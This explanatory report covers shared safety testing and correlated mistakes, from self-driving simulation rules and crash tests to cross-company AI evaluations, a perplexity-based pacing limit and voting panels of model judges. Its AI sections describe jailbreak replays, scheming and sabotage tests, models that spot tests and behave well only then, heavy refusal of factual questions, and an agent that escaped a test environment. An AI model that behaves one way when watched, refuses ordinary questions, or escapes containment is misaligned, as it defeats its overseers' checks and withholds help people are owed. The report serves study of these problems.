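The results also don't transfer directly to real roads. The models that Jaeger and colleagues studied drove at less than 35 km/h through lanes without fixed obstacles. Fail2Drive limits its conclusions to simulation, and argues that a model needs to cope with surprises in CARLA before it can be expected to cope with them on a road, but that success in CARLA isn't enough. A carmaker's system has different sensors and training data from real roads, so it might stop at the wall and fail somewhere else.

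## How do carmakers and regulators share driving tests?

Carmakers share suppliers, file formats and libraries of traffic scenarios, but each company still decides most of what it tests. The United Nations rules on automated driving that governments approved in June 2026 let manufacturers choose the scenarios and the simulator, while European Union law lists some situations that every manufacturer must cover. Crash tests of ordinary cars give the clearest evidence of how a fixed public test affects car design. Rival carmakers strengthened the side of the car that testers crashed, and some left the other side much weaker.

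### Tools, formats and libraries

Academic groups mostly use one simulator, CARLA, but carmakers can buy from several commercial suppliers or build their own. Applied Intuition's *18 of the top 20 automakers trust our solutions* presents customers such as Volkswagen Group and the shuttle operator May Mobility. According to Applied Intuition's *Advancing Autonomy*, the company sells operating systems and self-driving software as well as development tools, so the 18 carmakers may not all use its simulator. Those that do can choose different roads, sensors and scenarios, but they would share any fault in the simulator, such as an unrealistic model of how radar behaves in rain.

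Waymo and Tesla build their own simulators. In a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, Waymo (2024) said it simulates about 20 million miles a day, or 100 years of real driving. A fault in Waymo's simulator won't necessarily be in Tesla's, but outsiders can't easily check whether both leave out the same situations.

Companies with different simulators can exchange scenarios using two file formats published by the standards body ASAM. OpenDRIVE describes a road, and OpenSCENARIO describes what the traffic on it does. A scenario written in these formats can run in any simulator that supports them, but the results may differ between simulators.

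The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI developed Safety Pool, a shared library of over 250,000 driving scenarios. SUNRISE, an EU research project, worked on linking separate databases so that users could search them together without merging them.

Companies can share a large scenario library and still run few of the same tests. If two companies each drew 1,000 scenarios at random from a library of 250,000, about four would be in both sets (1,000 × 1,000 / 250,000). But many scenarios may be variations on one situation, such as a car cutting in at different speeds, so two companies could run almost entirely different scenarios and still miss the same situations.

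### What the UN rules leave open

The forum that writes international vehicle rules, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has produced two versions of its rules on automated driving because countries control car safety differently. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The version that suits both systems, a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), passed on 24 June 2026 with the votes of twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, according to UNECE's *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). The GTR doesn't change any country's law by itself.

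The other version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It is not yet in force, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported instead that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

Both versions require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, and report problems after their cars go on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, found that it sets no quantitative performance requirements and requires no particular technology. The session minutes accompanying UNECE's *Draft Guidance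 and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

The manufacturer chooses the scenarios. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. (Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it gains if carmakers think the requirements are demanding.) A manufacturer must explain how it finds and generates scenarios for normal driving, dangerous situations and equipment failures. It must also set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to decide whether the scenarios cover the conditions the car is meant to drive in. Assessors then judge whether the results from simulation, test tracks and public roads are together sufficient, and can reject the safety case if not.

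Manufacturers also choose the simulator. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road-safety regulator's summary of the draft, refers to the testing environment "that the manufacturer used". UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), which the forum adopted with the main text, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

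Carmakers found the draft too detailed about how to prove that a simulator is reliable and too vague about what to simulate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, objected that the requirements for credible simulation extended to the qualifications of individual staff. The draft also gave no guidance on how many scenarios would be enough, which the group said created an "infinite test space".

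Authorities may run their own tests to check a manufacturer's claims, but the tests can differ between cars. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) explains that the scenarios depend on the driving feature, the conditions it is designed for and the manufacturer's safety case. Authorities would therefore test a motorway system and a city taxi differently.

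UN delegates considered sharing more. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a January 2024 paper called "UNECE Scenario Catalogue". UNECE's *Scenario-based assessments* records that by a November 2025 workshop in Paris, participants had moved from the idea of a scenario database to a tool for sharing information. The forum's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on the subject in September 2026. UNECE's *Proposal of terms of reference for the task force* bars it from proposing scenarios for use in regulations or a regulatory catalogue.

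Every manufacturer still at least starts from the same list of ways that pedestrians, cyclists and animals may behave, which is in an annex to the rules. Manufacturers and authorities may also come to apply the rules more uniformly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance dated 13 November 2026 is meant to achieve this, and China told the forum that its national version would have more detailed provisions.

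For now, two carmakers can satisfy the rules with different scenarios, simulators and targets. They are therefore less likely to tune their cars to the same quirk in a test, but their results are hard to compare. Their tests could still converge if they hire the same consultants, buy the same coverage software or learn what a particular assessor wants to see.

Assessors could also help catch shared faults, because they see safety cases from several manufacturers. If one company's car fails to recognize a fallen tree, an assessor could ask the next company about fallen trees. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which is concerned about trade secrets, says assessments should "not be influenced by information obtained during assessment of a competitor's system". A strict rule of this kind would protect those secrets, but it would also keep the next company from getting a useful warning.

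### A minimum list in Europe

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles prescribe more, including a minimum set of traffic scenarios that manufacturers must use wherever they are relevant. For example, in towns and on rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian from view, the car must instead reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

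The rules also specify when a car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it. The required thresholds follow the formula

minimum time to collision = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the braking rate, ρ is the time the system takes to start braking (0.1 seconds), and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The braking rate is lower for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, since hard braking could throw them over.

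| Difference in speed | Threshold for most vehicles | Threshold with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

If the other vehicle leaves more time than this and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, the automated car must avoid a collision. If it leaves less time, the car may only be able to soften the impact.

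Another rule affects whether different companies' cars are compatible. A car turning across oncoming traffic must leave enough of a gap for an oncoming driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at no more than 3 m/s². All manufacturers therefore start from the same estimate of what others on the road can do. The law coordinates them explicitly, but this works only if the oncoming car, whoever built it, can react within 1.5 seconds.

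The list is a minimum, and a manufacturer must add scenarios of its own for situations the list leaves out. It may depart from the list's figures if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle is still safe.

Even a prescribed test can differ between manufacturers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for cars that park themselves. In one, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car has to stop. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. So one company could pass with a dummy the size of a toddler and another with one the size of a ten-year-old, unless the approval authority objected.

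For pedestrians and cyclists, the 2022 rules allow manufacturers to take guidance from the scenarios of Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers. These consumer tests are more uniform than the UN rules because the testers choose the conditions and apply them to every car.

### The side that nobody tested

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a new crash test. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Many cars did badly at first. Thirteen carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three quarters of those models then earned the top rating, "good".

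IIHS then ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs from different makers, all of which had been rated good on the driver's side.

| Vehicle | Result on the passenger's side |
|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good |
| Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

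Comparing the two sides of a car comes closer than the language model studies to isolating the effect of a test, because both sides have the same manufacturer, engineers and materials, but only one had counted towards the rating. Six of the seven companies had built cars that did worse on the unrated side.

Some of that drop could be due to selection. IIHS chose cars that already had the highest driver's-side rating, so their passenger's-side results could only match it or be lower. Carmakers also have a good reason to protect the driver first, since a moving car always has a driver but may not have a passenger. But neither explanation easily accounts for a difference as large as the RAV4's.

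Rating passenger-side protection seems to have improved it. IIHS began doing so in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good. The SUVs were a different class of vehicle, so comparing the two sets of results gives only a rough measure of the improvement.

Automatic emergency braking has followed a similar course. In 2024 IIHS introduced a harder test of whether cars brake for vehicles ahead. It uses higher speeds, and its targets include a motorcycle and a lorry trailer. Three of the first ten small SUVs tested were rated good or acceptable. A year later, 22 of 30 vehicles were. The second group included other kinds of vehicle, but carmakers had evidently made the new test a priority or already had systems that could pass it.

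In tests published in January 2025, IIHS found the same weakness in two of three carmakers' pedestrian-braking systems. It drove three 2023 models at 25 miles an hour towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes, which in some runs included reflective strips or a reflective jacket. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once. Reflective strips, which make people easier for human drivers to see, made the Honda and Mazda systems less likely to respond.

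The dummy in the usual ratings wears no reflective clothing, so all three companies could have overlooked the problem without losing points. The problem was severe in only two of the three cars, probably because of differences in the companies' sensors or software. Three cars are too few to estimate how common the weakness is.

### Failures on real roads

Automated vehicles from different companies have crashed around emergency vehicles, but the crashes described here are poor evidence of a common fault. In August 2021 the US regulator began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were at work. These scenes generally involved stationary vehicles, and a human was supposed to be watching the road. Two years later, a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco.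 The fire engine was moving through a junction and had entered the oncoming lane to get past a red light.

Companies are even harder to compare on how their cars handle school buses and dark traffic lights, because the best-known cases involve only Waymo. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 occasions in autumn 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, and Waymo issued a software recall that December. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but some stopped and waited while remote staff dealt with a backlog of requests for confirmation. Waymo had by far the largest driverless fleet in the city, so the reports can't show whether a rival's cars would have coped better.

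Public data don't allow a fair comparison of failure rates. Since 2021 the United States has required companies to report certain crashes, but Consumer Reports (2026) points out that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a fifth of the crash rate of one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles. Consumer Reports also wants companies to disclose whether a car was outside its intended conditions and whether remote staff were involved.

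To tell whether companies' errors are correlated, researchers would need to know how often each company's cars encountered a particular situation, such as a stopped school bus at dusk, and how often they handled it correctly. Mileage alone wouldn't show this. Two fleets never face exactly the same event on the road, so a common set of staged or simulated scenes would give a much clearer answer.

There is also little public evidence about how different companies' vehicles treat each other. In December 2024, a Waymo car in West Hollywood, California, braked but still hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at about 4 miles an hour. Waymo said its software had classified the robot as an inanimate object. Serve said a remote supervisor had been controlling the robot at the time, so the collision was not purely between two automated systems.

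Cars from the same developer can also have awkward encounters. In 2024, Waymo cars manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park kept honking at one another at night, because Waymo had programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. The company changed the software after neighbours complained. A crash database would not include an incident like this, because nobody crashed. For the same reason, it would not include two rival cars that stopped at a junction and waited for each other.

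## Do shared safety tests make AI companies behave alike?

There is little evidence so far that shared safety tests make AI companies behave alike, partly because companies rarely include safety results in their release announcements. Companies have tested each other's models, and governments have tested models from several companies, but the best-documented changes that followed were repairs to one company's product. A November 2026 proposal would set a common limit on how capable models may become.

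### Competing on safety

Duan's essay *Race to the Top* argues for safety benchmarks, noting that researchers already compete for high scores. If the field respected a test of honesty as much as tests of mathematics, companies would have a reason to compete on honesty. A public score would also show which methods work and give researchers, including those in China, a career reason to work on safety. Regulators could look at the best scores to see what is achievable before deciding what to require.

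Duan argues that a company that wants its models to be both safe and admired will spend more on safety if a good safety score impresses customers and colleagues. As a precedent, Duan cites a voluntary contest among Finnish building sites, in which inspectors visited without notice. More than 70% of sites took part, and the contest prevented an estimated 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a developer can study a published benchmark for months before taking it.

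Duan doubts that enough good safety benchmarks will appear by default. A company may avoid publishing a test that makes its models look bad, or promote one that they happen to do well on.

OpenAI (2025) took a similar view after exchanging tests with Anthropic, writing that laboratories should "hold each other accountable and raise the bar" for safety testing. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI asks leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles, which would be explicit coordination. The race Duan describes can happen without an agreement if every company expects its rivals and customers to look at the same score.

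### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret from users | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all had perfect scores |
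| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models were slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the rest |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards | o3 and o4-mini generally did better than the Claude models |
| Answering factual questions without making things up | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
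| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

Anthropic's tests covered misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

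The two companies' models therefore had different strengths, but OpenAI warns against treating the results as an exact comparison. For the second test in the table, people had searched for conversations that made particular models disobey, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to the other models. It had developed these conversations to attack its own models, so it expected Claude to do well. Other prompts might have worked better against Claude.

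Replaying attacks this way is still useful for studying shared weaknesses. If a prompt that defeats one company's model also defeats its rival's, the two share a weakness. The Claude models resisted most of these prompts, so many of the weaknesses were not shared. Researchers would also need to try prompts that defeat Claude on the other company's models before concluding that the companies' weaknesses are mostly different.

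The results on factual questions show how a common score could make companies behave alike. Suppose one model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The second model wins if the score counts right answers, and the first wins if the score penalizes only wrong answers. If the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, they tie at zero. Companies competing on the same score would have a reason to move toward the same balance between caution and usefulness, set by whoever wrote the scoring rule.

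There is no good evidence that the exercise changed a model. OpenAI says that GPT-5, launched that August, was less prone to flattery and invented facts and better at resisting misuse. The company credits its own training methods for much of this, and describes Anthropic's findings as generally in line with research it was already doing. GPT-5 came out weeks after the exercise, probably too soon for the results to have influenced its training much.

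The exchange exposed OpenAI's models to situations outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "Bizarre Behavior". This resembles the pooled testing in Popov and Littlewood's model, where each developer's system faces both developers' suites. The exchange was useful because the two companies' tests differed. If both had already used one standard suite, swapping it would have taught them very little.

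### Government testers and open tools

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought more standard software would help in future. The British government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) had already released Inspect, a free tool for testing language models, in 2024. Anthropic followed in October 2025 with Petri, which automates much of a safety test. An auditor model plays the user and leads the model being tested through an invented situation, then another model scores the conversation. Anthropic's first trial used 111 starting instructions on 14 models from several companies.

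Petri runs on Inspect, so a team that adopts it shares two layers of software with other users. This makes results easier to compare. But if the auditor model never tests for a kind of misbehavior, or the judge model consistently scores it wrongly, everyone who relies on Petri may overlook the same problem. Teams can reduce this risk by writing their own scenarios and choosing different auditor and judge models.

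Governments have also tested models together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They and their counterpart in Singapore ran a separate trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 and reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Much of the early work therefore went into getting the testers to agree with each other.

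Government testing provides the clearest examples of developers changing their systems in response to test results. In September 2025 OpenAI said that American government researchers had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of a jailbreak that government testers found.

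These repairs are weak evidence for a race to the top. The testers were attacking particular products, often with access the public did not have, and the companies were responding to a specific danger rather than a rival's higher score. The changes mainly affected the protective software around a model, so two companies could each fix every flaw the same government team reported and still have models that behave quite differently.

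### When a model recognizes the test

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is therefore a bigger problem for safety tests than for mathematics tests. A model that detects a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, but one that detects a safety test may only have to behave well until the test ends.

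Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models would deceive users, and half of those recognize the test and behave honestly during it. The developer discards the ten that fail. Ten of the remaining 90 (11%) would still deceive users. If all 20 recognized the test, every candidate would pass. Rival companies could then publish identical perfect scores even if their models were not equally honest. Duan warned that a crude honesty test could favor models that are good at hiding dishonesty.

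Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models from several developers 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of a model acting as an agent than in ordinary chat.

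Recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. The researchers altered the models' written reasoning to check this, so the evidence is more than a correlation.

Whether publishing a test makes it easier to recognize is less certain. Models learn from text on the web, which includes papers, sample questions and discussions about well-known tests, so it would be surprising if publication never mattered. But a test can also give itself away by being artificial. In one of OpenAI's password tests, the user asks for an acrostic poem that reveals the password in capital letters, adds that the password is not "mushroom", and pastes in a long passage about mushrooms. A model could notice that something was odd without having read about the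 test. (In OpenAI's excerpts, Opus 4 identified such requests as attempts to trick it. Recognizing an attack is not the same as recognizing a test, since real users attack models too.)

Researchers could measure how much publishing a test helps models recognize it by writing two similar tests, publishing one, and waiting for developers to train new models. If the recognition rate rose from 60% to 85% for the published test and from 60% to 75% for the private one, publication would account for ten points of the 25-point rise. The other 15 would come from models getting better at spotting tests in general, so keeping tests private would not prevent that part of the rise.

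The problem seems likely to grow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of both testing and training, and today's main methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He therefore wants developers to agree on limits that depend partly on a different kind of measurement.

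### A limit based on predicting text

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry believed development might have to slow down but that no company could risk doing so alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed perplexity as a measure developers could share.

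Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Most developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given N tokens of text that the model has not seen, its log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and a lower number is better. If the model gives the right token a probability of 50% every time, its log-perplexity is 0.69. Pachocki expects new and powerful capabilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

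OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A measure that shows this change is an attractive basis for a limit, and it doesn't depend on a model behaving well during a safety test.

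On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

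Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining loss and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but pointed out that this loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two problems that Anthropic sees with a limit on pretraining: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

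Strong evidence suggests that pretraining loss doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite coming out almost three years apart. A pretraining limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI added in later stages of training. Such a limit would have more effect now, because pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

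A company approaching a limit might also game the measure to make its model look less capable, which is the reverse of its incentive on a leaderboard. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would catch a trick this crude, but a company could use subtler ones, or change its training method in a way that makes the score genuinely hard to interpret.

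Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is −75 for both. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.75. If the second divides it into 110, its log-perplexity is 0.68, which is within Pachocki's range. At the pace Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, that gap equals about five months of progress. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so under a simple limit Anthropic's models would look closer to the threshold than they are.

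A fairly simple solution to this problem is to divide by the number of characters in the passage instead of the number of tokens. Companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could easily assemble the text.

### From a yardstick to an agreement

Perplexity has already begun to serve as a focal point. OpenAI published its figures without requiring anything of its rivals. Outsiders including Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and Anthropic released its own curve twelve days after OpenAI's. No contract or law was involved, and Kaplan took part despite seeing drawbacks in basing a limit on the measure.

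A company that stops at an agreed limit risks more than one that publishes its perplexity. Publishing gives rivals some information about its progress, but stopping could lose it customers to a company that continues. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Each company would therefore want proof that the others had stopped too. Altman has suggested building on the White House Accords, under which laboratories had already agreed to develop safety standards, according to Mowshowitz.

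Some of the danger could remain even if every company obeyed a limit. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them in large models, and progress might then be very fast if someone lifted or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favor the limit, provided that an independent body judges compliance, because it would gain some time and companies could add other restrictions later.

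Anthropic's concern about reinforcement learning is the most relevant to how similar models become. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably all put more effort into reinforcement learning. Several of them buy reinforcement learning environments from the same suppliers, so a common limit on pretraining could make their training more alike in a way nobody had agreed to. Their models might still behave differently, since GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but differed clearly in Anthropic's safety tests.

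## When do shared mistakes do harm?

Shared mistakes do the most harm when people use one system to check another, when many systems face the same difficulty at once, or when nobody can step in after a failure. In other settings, they may do no more damage than the same number of unrelated mistakes. Job applicants can even be better off on average when every employer uses the same system.

### Three votes or one

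Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a user goes with the majority. If the models fail independently, at least two of them will be wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra models have added nothing.

Panels of leading models gain less from voting than they would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, using 400 pairs with a known right choice. The three models were right 92% of the time on average. With independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. Pairs of models erred together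 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the average member's 71%. This can happen because two models that share a mistake will outvote a third that is right.

Statisticians summarize the loss as an effective number of votes. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

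n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.56 on the 400 pairs, so the models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent votes. The number of independent votes doesn't predict accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 votes but was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the original three models.

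In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel of nine models from seven companies. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The right answer to each question was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

| Test | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Effective votes |
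|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, since a user would have to know in advance which model was best. But nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on MNLI. Standard methods that give more weight to reliable models recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

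False confidence may be a bigger problem than lost accuracy. People who run such panels often treat disagreement as a sign that a human should look at the case. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and wrong on 29 of those. If a human had reviewed only the split verdicts, those 29 errors would have gone through unseen, whereas nine independent models would almost never all choose the same wrong answer. (Some of the 29 may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed.)

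Shared mistakes can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten smaller judges vote on 100 pairs of responses. An analyst who treats the 1,000 votes as independent observations will underestimate the role of luck, because the judges tend to be wrong about the same pairs. On one category of questions, the researchers found a statistically significant difference in 79% of repeated samples when they treated the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair as a single observation. On mathematics questions, the choice of method hardly mattered.

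### When one model marks another

A panel at least has several members. Many developers use a single model as the judge, and Kim and colleagues measured how shared mistakes distort its marks. They took the most accurate model from each of several companies and treated its answers to exam questions as the answer key. A second model then got credit whenever it gave the same answer as the judge. The resulting error in its score is

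(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the judge is wrong)

Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A weaker model gets 4 of those 20 right and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 10. The judge marks the 4 right answers wrong and the 10 wrong answers right, so the model's score is 6 points too high. A stronger model might get 12 of the 20 right and repeat the judge's wrong answer on 5, which would make its score 7 points too low.

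The real results followed this pattern. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Such a judge makes models look closer in ability than they are, and is least useful for recognizing a model that has become more accurate than the judge. If a developer also trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the training rewards the mistakes that the model shares with the judge.

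### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Even without any checking, shared mistakes can harm people who compete with each other. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems that share components. They usually compare it to a farm that grows one crop and loses everything to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions, when nothing comparable to a crop disease occurs.

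In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, and each firm cares only about hiring the one star among them. A firm's own ranking puts the star first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%.

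If both firms use the algorithm, they work from one list and hire its top two names. One of them gets the star 85% of the time (70% + 15%). If both use their own rankings, whoever hires first gets the star 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases the star is still available, and the other firm has a fresh list. It finds the star if its list has the star first (60%), or has the star second, just below the person who has already gone (10%). Together the firms get the star

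0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

or 88% of the time. The table shows each firm's own chance of hiring the star, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both will adopt it and end up with 42.5% each, when they could have had 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver has good reason to take it.

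Their theorem is more general than this example. Under two fairly mild conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The danger comes from an algorithm that is only slightly better than the independent judgments it replaces. An algorithm that always put the star first would clearly help.

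### What applicants gain

When firms lose, applicants don't necessarily lose too. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs, in which every firm wants the best people but sees only an imperfect score for each. Whether the firms share one score or each produce their own affects who gets hired and where, but not how many people find work, because the number of jobs is fixed.

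If firms share a score, an applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can choose a favorite. With separate scores, an applicant may qualify at only one firm, perhaps one they rank low. Applicants therefore end up, on average, at firms they like better when the score is shared.

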